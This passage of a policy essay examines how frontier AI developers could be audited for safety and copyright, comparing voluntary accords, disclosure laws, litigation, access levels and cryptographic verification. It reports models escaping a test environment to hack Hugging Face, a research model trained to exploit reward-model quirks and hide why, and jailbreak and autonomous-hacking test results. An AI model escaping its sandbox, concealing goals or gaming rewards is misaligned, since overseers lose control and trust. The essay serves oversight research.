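Suppose Halden had signed the accord, and its auditor found that Halden's monitoring would probably miss a break-in at the water utility. The auditor would tell the board committee, which should then make sure Halden improved the monitoring. If the committee decided to wait until after a profitable product launch, the accord would not require anyone to tell the government, the utility or the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would send the report to the Under Secretary and Halden at the same time.

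There is also no penalty for ignoring the accord, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, which is best placed to act against a company that breaks its public promises.

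The companies are probably under more pressure than the accord's text suggests. In October the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In June the government had switched off two of Anthropic's models without any new statute, and a signatory that openly abandoned the accord could reasonably fear similar treatment. But this pressure depends on what officials happen to want, and it gives companies and the public no standard to cite.

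On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

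If the companies keep to these dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, while the first judgment of adequacy under the FRONTIER Act could take more than two years. The speed of voluntary audits is an advantage because models change every few months.

But hiring an auditor only starts the process, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The Reuters report does not name an auditor chosen by any of the six. The accord also does not specify who may serve as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of vastly different rigour. One might give its auditor six months and full access to its staff, while another pays for a week of interviews. Her firm would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave the gap she describes.

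Two of the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called the accord a start, and its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the accord is a trial run, Congress could sensibly delay a bill until it sees how the first audits go, then write the useful parts into law. But Congress would learn very little from audits whose results only the companies' boards had seen.

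The accord does not help the novelist, because all four layers concern what a model might do and how well the company controls it. An auditor could complete a thorough review without asking where Halden got its books.

### Published reports without inspection

Congress could instead make developers publish information without giving anyone access to check it. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) takes this approach. Don Beyer introduced it on 26 March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The FTC would write the disclosure rules with the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office.

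Many developers already publish something similar, but each chooses its own headings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that the bill would clarify and standardise the practice. If Halden and its competitors all had to answer the same questions about testing, a reader could see, for example, that Halden had tested for cyberattacks only in English while the others had used ten languages. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the bill, hopes such comparisons will push companies to compete on safety.

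A report costs much less than an audit, and Halden wouldn't have to show anyone its weights. TechNet, a leading industry group, supports federal transparency rules in general. But a published report can be riskier for a developer than a confidential audit, because any potential plaintiff can read it. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks the bill is more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. Two of his colleagues, Daniel King and Samuel Hammond, have praised the FRONTIER Act, so even people who want light regulation disagree about whether reports are the lighter option.

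Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, expects companies to be wary of rules written by an agency accused of politicisation. The same worry applies to audits, but a disclosure rule gives officials fewer chances to single out one company, as long as every developer has to answer the same questions.

The larger weakness is that a disclosure rule rewards companies that test less rigorously. Suppose Halden runs a demanding test, finds a serious problem and reports it. A competitor runs an easy test, finds nothing and reports that. Both reports are true, but Halden looks worse. A competitor that lied would look best of all until somebody found out. The FTC could then bring a case for deception, but it would first need a whistleblower, a leak or an investigation to learn that the report was false.

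### Investigations after an accident

Opponents of an audit right can fairly argue that existing tools already brought OpenAI under intense scrutiny after a 2026 incident in which its models reached beyond their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By early November, the FTC, a Senate subcommittee and a group of state attorneys general were looking into the incident. The attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana had also opened their own inquiries, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. OpenAI also faces a class action in a California court.

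The inquiries may also uncover facts that a test of the model would miss. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made, instead of treating the model as a rogue actor. Those facts are in internal messages. The New York Times has already reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal security warnings months before the hacking began.

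That report shows that damaging evidence can come out without a new law, but also how late it can come. An auditor who had seen the warnings in the spring could have asked what OpenAI had done about them while there was still time to act.

The threat of legal action may still make companies more careful. In the prospectus for its stock market flotation, Anthropic warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits deter a company most when it can afford to pay for the harm. If a model contributed to thousands of deaths, the damages might exceed everything its developer owned, and the developer would ignore the part it could not pay when deciding how careful to be. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of the accord, wants both stronger liability and regulation.

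### What copyright lawsuits have opened

Opponents have a better case on copyright, because the harm has already happened and courts are used to examining it. Judges have made AI companies open their training data to the people suing them, and have had to decide who may inspect it, where, and which parts they may see.

*Tremblay v. OpenAI* shows how a lawsuit can open training data to inspection. Writers including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman began suing OpenAI in California in the summer of 2023. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on rules for inspecting the training data. OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer with no internet connection in its San Francisco office. The writers' lawyers and experts had to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a confidentiality agreement, and leave their phones outside. They could take notes but not copy any training data into them.

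Rules like these usually accompany a protective order, in which a judge limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. The most sensitive material often goes only to outside lawyers and approved experts, so an author who wins access to the data may never see it herself.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. OpenAI gave the newspaper's team two virtual machines for searching the training data. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the material, but without the file names and folders that showed where the articles had been used. OpenAI blamed a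 settings change that the newspaper had requested, and denied that any evidence was lost.

The newspaper did not accuse OpenAI of doing this deliberately. But its experts had to redo about a week's work. Any outside auditor who works on a developer's machines could lose results the same way. The simplest protection is to let the auditor keep a sealed copy of the results where the developer can't change it.

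The fiercest dispute has been over users' ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times wanted to know how often the chatbot reproduced its journalism, which bears on both whether ChatGPT copies the newspaper's work and whether it draws away its readers. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September.

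The two sides then disagreed over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that removing those details, limiting the sample and keeping it under the protective order gave users enough privacy.

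Stein now handles both cases because a judicial panel moved the California authors' suit to New York in April 2025 and combined it with the newspaper's and others. The Justice Department joined the larger legal dispute on OpenAI's side in September 2026.

These cases support the claim that existing law can produce evidence, but they undermine the claim that compelled access inevitably spreads secrets. If a court can let a developer's opponents inspect its training data in a locked room, Congress could presumably let a neutral auditor do so on similar terms. An audit of training records would also be less intrusive in one respect, since comparing a file list with a catalogue of novels doesn't require access to anyone's private conversations.

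### The copyright owners' reply

Copyright owners answer that discovery helps only those who have already sued and can keep paying. The newspaper searched the training data on OpenAI's machines more than ten months after suing, and it took just over two years to get a final ruling on the chat logs. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024 alone, which very few novelists could afford.

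The protective orders would also generally prevent the newspaper's experts from telling the novelist if they came across her book while searching for articles. She would have to bring her own case and have her own experts look for the same file, perhaps on the same computer. A neutral auditor could search for the articles and the book at the same time.

Discovery does produce much richer evidence than the TRAIN Act would. A subpoena under the Act might get the novelist four lines from a file list. In a lawsuit she could ask where Halden got the books, who approved the download and what the staff said about it at the time, and she could question those people under oath. The Act would be most useful as a cheap way to find out whether an expensive lawsuit was worth starting.

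Class actions weaken the owners' complaint about cost. A few authors can sue on behalf of thousands, and their lawyers often take a share of the winnings instead of charging by the hour. The authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* obtained a $1.5 billion settlement this way. But lawyers take such cases when they expect a large payment, and a judge has to approve the group. The *Bartz* group covered only books that met certain conditions, including registration with the Copyright Office. A writer who had never registered her work got no money from that case and didn't learn whether her work had been used, but she could still have asked under the TRAIN Act.

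## How much access auditors need, and whether secrets can be protected

How much Halden has to reveal depends on what the auditor is investigating. A list of book titles, a set of model weights and an engineer's private doubts differ in their value to a competitor and in how Halden can protect them.

| Access | What a safety auditor can do | What the safety auditor may miss | What a copyright auditor can do | What the copyright auditor may miss |
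|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Ask dangerous questions and try to talk the model past its safeguards | Abilities hidden behind refusals and filters; failures on inputs nobody tried | See whether the model recites a work | Works used in training that the model doesn't recite |
| Weight | Run the model without filters, retrain it, search automatically for inputs that make it fail, study its internals | Tests that staff skipped or ignored; how the company uses the model | Measure how strongly the model predicts each word of a work | Where the copy came from; works that left little trace |
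| Records | Compare public claims with internal results, incidents and decisions | Faults that nobody at the company looked for | Find a work in the file list and trace its source | Works in deleted or mislabelled files |

Some arrangements fall in between. For example, a developer can show an auditor the probability the model gave each token without handing over the weights, which is enough for some statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data.

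### Why queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument against relying on query access, which is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. If Halden's model gives harmless answers to 50 questions about biological weapons, the auditor still doesn't know how it would answer others. Testing by query can therefore prove that a model can give dangerous answers, but it can't rule that out.

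Auditors who rely on queries also have a hard time separating the model from the software around it. If the chatbot refuses to help plan an attack on the water utility, the refusal might come from the model's training or from a separate filter, which a thief who stole the weights would leave behind. If Halden knew the questions in advance, it could also adjust the answers to them without fixing anything else.

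An auditor with the weights can search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor's software calculates how small changes to a prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden answer, keeps the changes that raise it, and repeats. The resulting prompt is often gibberish that no human tester would have typed. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see what it can do once it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, so the retrained model better shows the risk from theft.

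Weight access can even provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With queries, the auditor can only look for a pattern in the answers. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a small program to guess from it whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally and so can't be tailoring its answers to them. But the program might have been too crude to detect such a representation, and methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

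Records help an auditor decide where to look. If Halden's staff tested only English prompts, the auditor can focus on other languages. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may need the training data to judge whether a developer used it lawfully.

A safety auditor who has the weights still needs to query the finished product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit because it shows how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who studies only the weights misses the filters, hidden instructions and tools that Halden adds before selling the model.

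### The search for a hidden objective

Casper and colleagues reasoned mostly from what each technique requires. A year later, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared teams with different access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 quirks in how these programs score answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited some of the remaining quirks, although they had never rewarded it for doing so. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from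 reward models, as well as the specific behaviors it was trained to show.

The researchers gave the teams three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the aim, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label.

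This result weakly supports Casper and colleagues. Only one team was limited to queries, and it may have failed because it was unlucky or less skilled. The other three had both weights and data, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. The data was probably unusually helpful, because it included documents that spelled out the quirks. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its developer would have no such documents for an auditor to find.

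Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel attempts. An auditor can run agents hundreds of times, so a low success rate is tolerable if somebody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

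*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, complicates the case for weight access. They tested an auditing agent on 56 models with planted behaviours. The agent did best with tools that only queried the model, with another model writing varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the agent, perhaps only because agents were not yet good at using them. But an auditor with good automation and only query access may find more than Casper and colleagues expected in 2024.

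### Four levels of assurance

AVERI, the auditing institute that endorsed the FRONTIER Act with reservations, has led an attempt to define a scale of auditor access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels", each adding to the access of the one below. It stresses that the costs are very uncertain, and its dates assumed early investment.

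| Level | Typical access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| 2. Moderate | Some access to internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
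| 3. High | Full access to weights, training data and records over several years | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

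The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. In 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such a checklist is sensible at level 1, but it works only if the company answers honestly. A level 2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and compare the results.

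Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could easily afford it. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier earns about $1.7 billion a year in revenue, so two $1 million audits would cost it just over 0.1 percent of that.

The scale suits safety audits better than copyright audits. Complete training data appears only at level 3, alongside years of monitoring that would not help the novelist. Her auditor would want only the training data from level 3 and could skip most of level 1. If a law gave both kinds of auditor a numbered level of access, the copyright auditor would therefore see much more than the job requires.

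### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has since had something close to level 2 access at Anthropic. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the gain came from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

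METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

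An outsider could calculate something like the index from published scores. But without internal data, they couldn't tell how much of a faster rise came from more computing power, more staff or more help from AI.

Records access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

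The public statement was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower one. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

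### What the redactions withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

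Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This matters more than usual because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another team might have settled on 1.4 from the same data. The news coverage was also less careful than the assessment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that summary didn't mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks.

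Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a competitor would want to know how a leading company had doubled its pace. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything embarrassing about its research. Three weeks before the assessment came out, the company had announced narrower redaction rights for some of its work with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that some information must stay private because it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

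The team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Sizov's October 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of its model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Those terms would be a good starting point for a statute. Congress could also have the auditor send the unredacted version to an agency, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, so that at least one outsider could check the reasoning.

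Other developers have accepted similar arrangements. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. Each company approved which of its non-public evidence could appear, but had no editorial control over the report. The companies gave this access voluntarily and could refuse it next time.

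### Agreements, locked rooms and borrowed laptops

An old way to protect a secret is to show it to an auditor only in a guarded room, after the auditor promises not to reveal it. The rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data in *Tremblay* follow this approach. Companies considering a merger do something similar when they let a "clean team" read confidential files but keep it out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

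This works for a model of any size, and the main costs are travel, lawyers and staff time. The auditor sees the evidence directly, but everyone else has to trust the auditor's account of it. The auditor could also leak secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. If Halden already trusts thousands of employees who might work for a rival next year, a handful of auditors who face professional penalties for leaking adds fairly little risk. An auditor who will be advising that rival next month is a greater concern, which is a reason to restrict auditors' consulting work.

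Secured computers let the auditor do more without taking material out of Halden's control. Halden could lend laptops that it monitors, as Anthropic has done for METR, or build an interface through which the auditor runs tests on weights that never leave Halden's servers. The auditor might first develop the tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them for Halden to run on the real one.

Such an interface is hard to build. Some results can reveal the weights indirectly. For example, an auditor who saw enough of the products of the weights and the signals passing through them might be able to work out the weights. Halden would have to refuse some requests, and somebody neutral would have to decide whether the refusals were justified. Halden could also watch the auditor's tests and train the next model to pass them. And the auditor would have only Halden's word that its servers had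 run the right test on the right model.

### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave deals with several of these problems. It is a sealed area of a chip whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. The chip can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded.

Suppose the auditor has a secret set of questions about breaking into water utilities. Halden puts its weights into the enclave, the auditor puts in the questions, and both sides agree on the program that will run. Only the scores come out, so Halden never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The attestation proves that the agreed program ran, and it can include a fingerprint of the weights to show which file the program ran on. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer and has checked the program can verify this.

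The same arrangement could compare the novelist's six books with Halden's 200,000 files and report only the matches. The comparison would need far less computing power than running a frontier model.

The method is still at an early stage for safety tests. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The sealed computation can run at close to normal speed, so most of the cost is likely to be engineering. A frontier model is spread across many chips, and the enclaves would have to protect all of them and the connections between them.

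The developer also usually physically holds the chips, so it has more opportunity to tamper with them than an ordinary hacker would. This probably doesn't matter much for a routine audit of a company with a reputation to lose. For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want inspectors to take some chips apart.

### Proofs about a model's answers

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of data that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer the model gives, the developer then produces a proof that those weights generated it. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof quickly, without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The proof is called "zero-knowledge" because it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

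Until recently these proofs were practical only for small models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) demonstrated them on simple classifiers, image networks and small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted a DeepSeek language model into a form that allows such proofs, which stay the same size however large the calculation. But producing the proofs was still slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on one processor core. At that rate, a 500-word answer would take more than a day.

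In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, which is much faster. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
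- One H100 chip and 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens a second.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.
- Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as producing it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

At this speed, proving the answers to an audit is practical, though proving every answer to every customer would take far too much computing. If each of Halden's 50 biological weapons questions, together with its answer, came to 1,024 tokens, proving all 50 answers would take less than eight minutes on one chip for a model like Maverick.

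FlashProve is also still a prototype. The team used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its reference checker accepts only valid claims. But FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the formal mathematics and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model gave a particular answer, not whether the answer was dangerous or whether the auditor had asked the right question.

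### Proofs about training

Proofs about training are further off but would be more useful to copyright owners. In principle, Halden could commit to its training data beforehand and then prove that training on that data alone had produced the finished weights, without revealing the data or the weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this kind of verification can work for frontier models. They focus mainly on laws that apply above a computing threshold, such as 10^26 operations, because regulators currently rely on developers to report how much computing they used. But there is vastly more to prove about a whole training run than about one answer. Brundage and colleagues include "proof of training" in level 3, which they thought might be ready by early 2027 at best.

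Such a proof would not settle the novelist's case either. A search of the committed data for an exact copy of her file would miss a version with different page breaks, so the auditor would still need to compare the text. The proof also would not reveal books that Halden had downloaded but never used.

### Is the audited model the one people use?

A licensed auditor could test Halden's model for three months, find it acceptable, and still not know whether the public is using the same model. Halden has a strong incentive to give the auditor its safest version.

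The obvious check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The auditor can record the hash of the file it tested, and Halden can later show that a file on its servers has the same hash. Changing even one of the model's weights would almost certainly change the hash, so if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

But the matching file might sit unused on a disk while a cheaper or more dangerous model answers customers. The right weights might also be running with a filter switched off, new hidden instructions, or a tool that lets the model run commands on other computers. Any of these changes could make an acceptable model dangerous without changing its hash. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which changes the hash completely but may barely affect the answers.

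The easiest way to check whether the audited copy matches the public service is to compare their behaviour. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, using ordinary customer accounts for the public service, and checks whether the pattern of answers differs. Brundage and colleagues expect level 2 auditors to develop such "statistical model signatures". Auditors could probably use them to detect if Halden substituted a much smaller model, but would be less likely to detect a version that behaved differently only when somebody asked about water pumps.

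Proofs of inference would make this check much stronger. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), FlashProve is meant to solve the problem of substitution, whether a routing service swaps in another model to save money or an attacker tampers with the output. The auditor could send 300 questions through ordinary accounts and only afterwards ask Halden to prove that the audited model had answered them. If Halden were using a different model for 1 percent of requests, chosen at random, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. For a model like Maverick, FlashProve would produce the proofs on one chip in less than an hour. The 2024 paper on verifiable evaluations proposes a similar challenge system, in which users check answers against the weights that a developer has had tested.

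This still covers only the model. To cover the rest of the product, Halden would have to commit to its hidden instructions, filters and list of tools, and run the software that combines them in an enclave that attests to what it loaded. Halden would also have to record every change in a log that it couldn't quietly edit. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's certificate lapse automatically after a material change, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. If every adjustment to a filter triggered a new audit, Halden would be slower to fix its filters.

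Models that Halden uses only internally are harder to check because the auditor can't test them through a customer account. The auditor would have to look for unexplained computing. If Halden's chips did a month of work that its records don't explain, it may have trained or run something it did not disclose. Tracking computing use accurately is technically difficult, and at lower levels of assurance auditors would mostly have to trust the company's figures.

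A developer could also substitute its training records. Halden could give the novelist's auditor a list of licensed books that it had never used to train the model. A hash of the list made today would show only that nobody had changed the list since. If Halden had to lodge the hash with a neutral body before training began, it could not rewrite the list after a complaint arrived. The auditor could then compare the list with the training logs and the amount of data the run consumed. Congress could require developers to lodge these hashes without waiting for a proof of training, because calculating a hash takes almost no computation and reveals none of the titles.

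## What tests can show about a model's safety

An auditor with the right model and full access to it still has to decide what the test results show. If Halden's model breaks into a copy of the water utility's network in a test, the auditor can easily conclude that it is capable of doing so. Showing that a model won't cause a disaster is much harder, because no auditor can try everything.

A safety audit could cover the five subjects in the table below. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

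| Subject | What the auditor can check directly | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model completed a particular attack or answered particular questions about weapons | Whether better prompts or tools would get more out of it; how much it would help a real attacker |
| Resistance to misuse | How many known tricks get past the safeguards | Whether somebody will find a new trick |
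| Conduct as an agent | How often the model broke the rules in test tasks | Why it broke them; whether it would do the same in real work |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy the weights; whether hired hackers reached them | Whether a foreign intelligence service could |
| Compliance with the safety framework | Whether staff ran the promised tests, and what they did about the results | Whether the limits are sensible; whether a model has crossed a vaguely worded one |

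Halden's limit of ten correct answers out of 50 takes minutes to check, but real rules can be vaguer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two competent auditors with the same results could disagree about how many systems are "many" and which ones count as hardened.

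### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose the auditor gives Halden's model 300 tasks in which it could do something dangerous, and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this bound.

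A failure rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate might be far lower, but 300 clean runs can't establish that. A model that failed once in every 200 uses would pass all 300 about 22 percent of the time. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the auditor would need roughly three million clean runs.

The 1 percent bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 tasks are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the auditor has only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 9.5 percent. If a customer later connects the model to software that controls water pumps, a bound calculated from chatbot questions no longer applies.

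Attackers are a worse problem because they don't pick their inputs at random. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 93 percent chance in 30.

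Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky, so it might catch the attacker before the thirtieth try. But the attacker only has to succeed once. After that, anyone who learns the trick can use it, and the refusal rate in the audit report is out of date.

### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

An auditor needs far fewer runs to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, reports results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It says the network's security design had been reviewed and no way in had been planted intentionally, so a model had to find its own.

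AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

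GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate on this network at about 78 percent. That is high enough to concern the water utility, even without a larger sample.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore better evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights than of what a customer could do with the public version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took it seriously, saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

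Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had more mixed results. It compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges that also had no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so an auditor who had seen only these results might have reported that the best-defended targets were still safe. The difficulty labels also seem fairly rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

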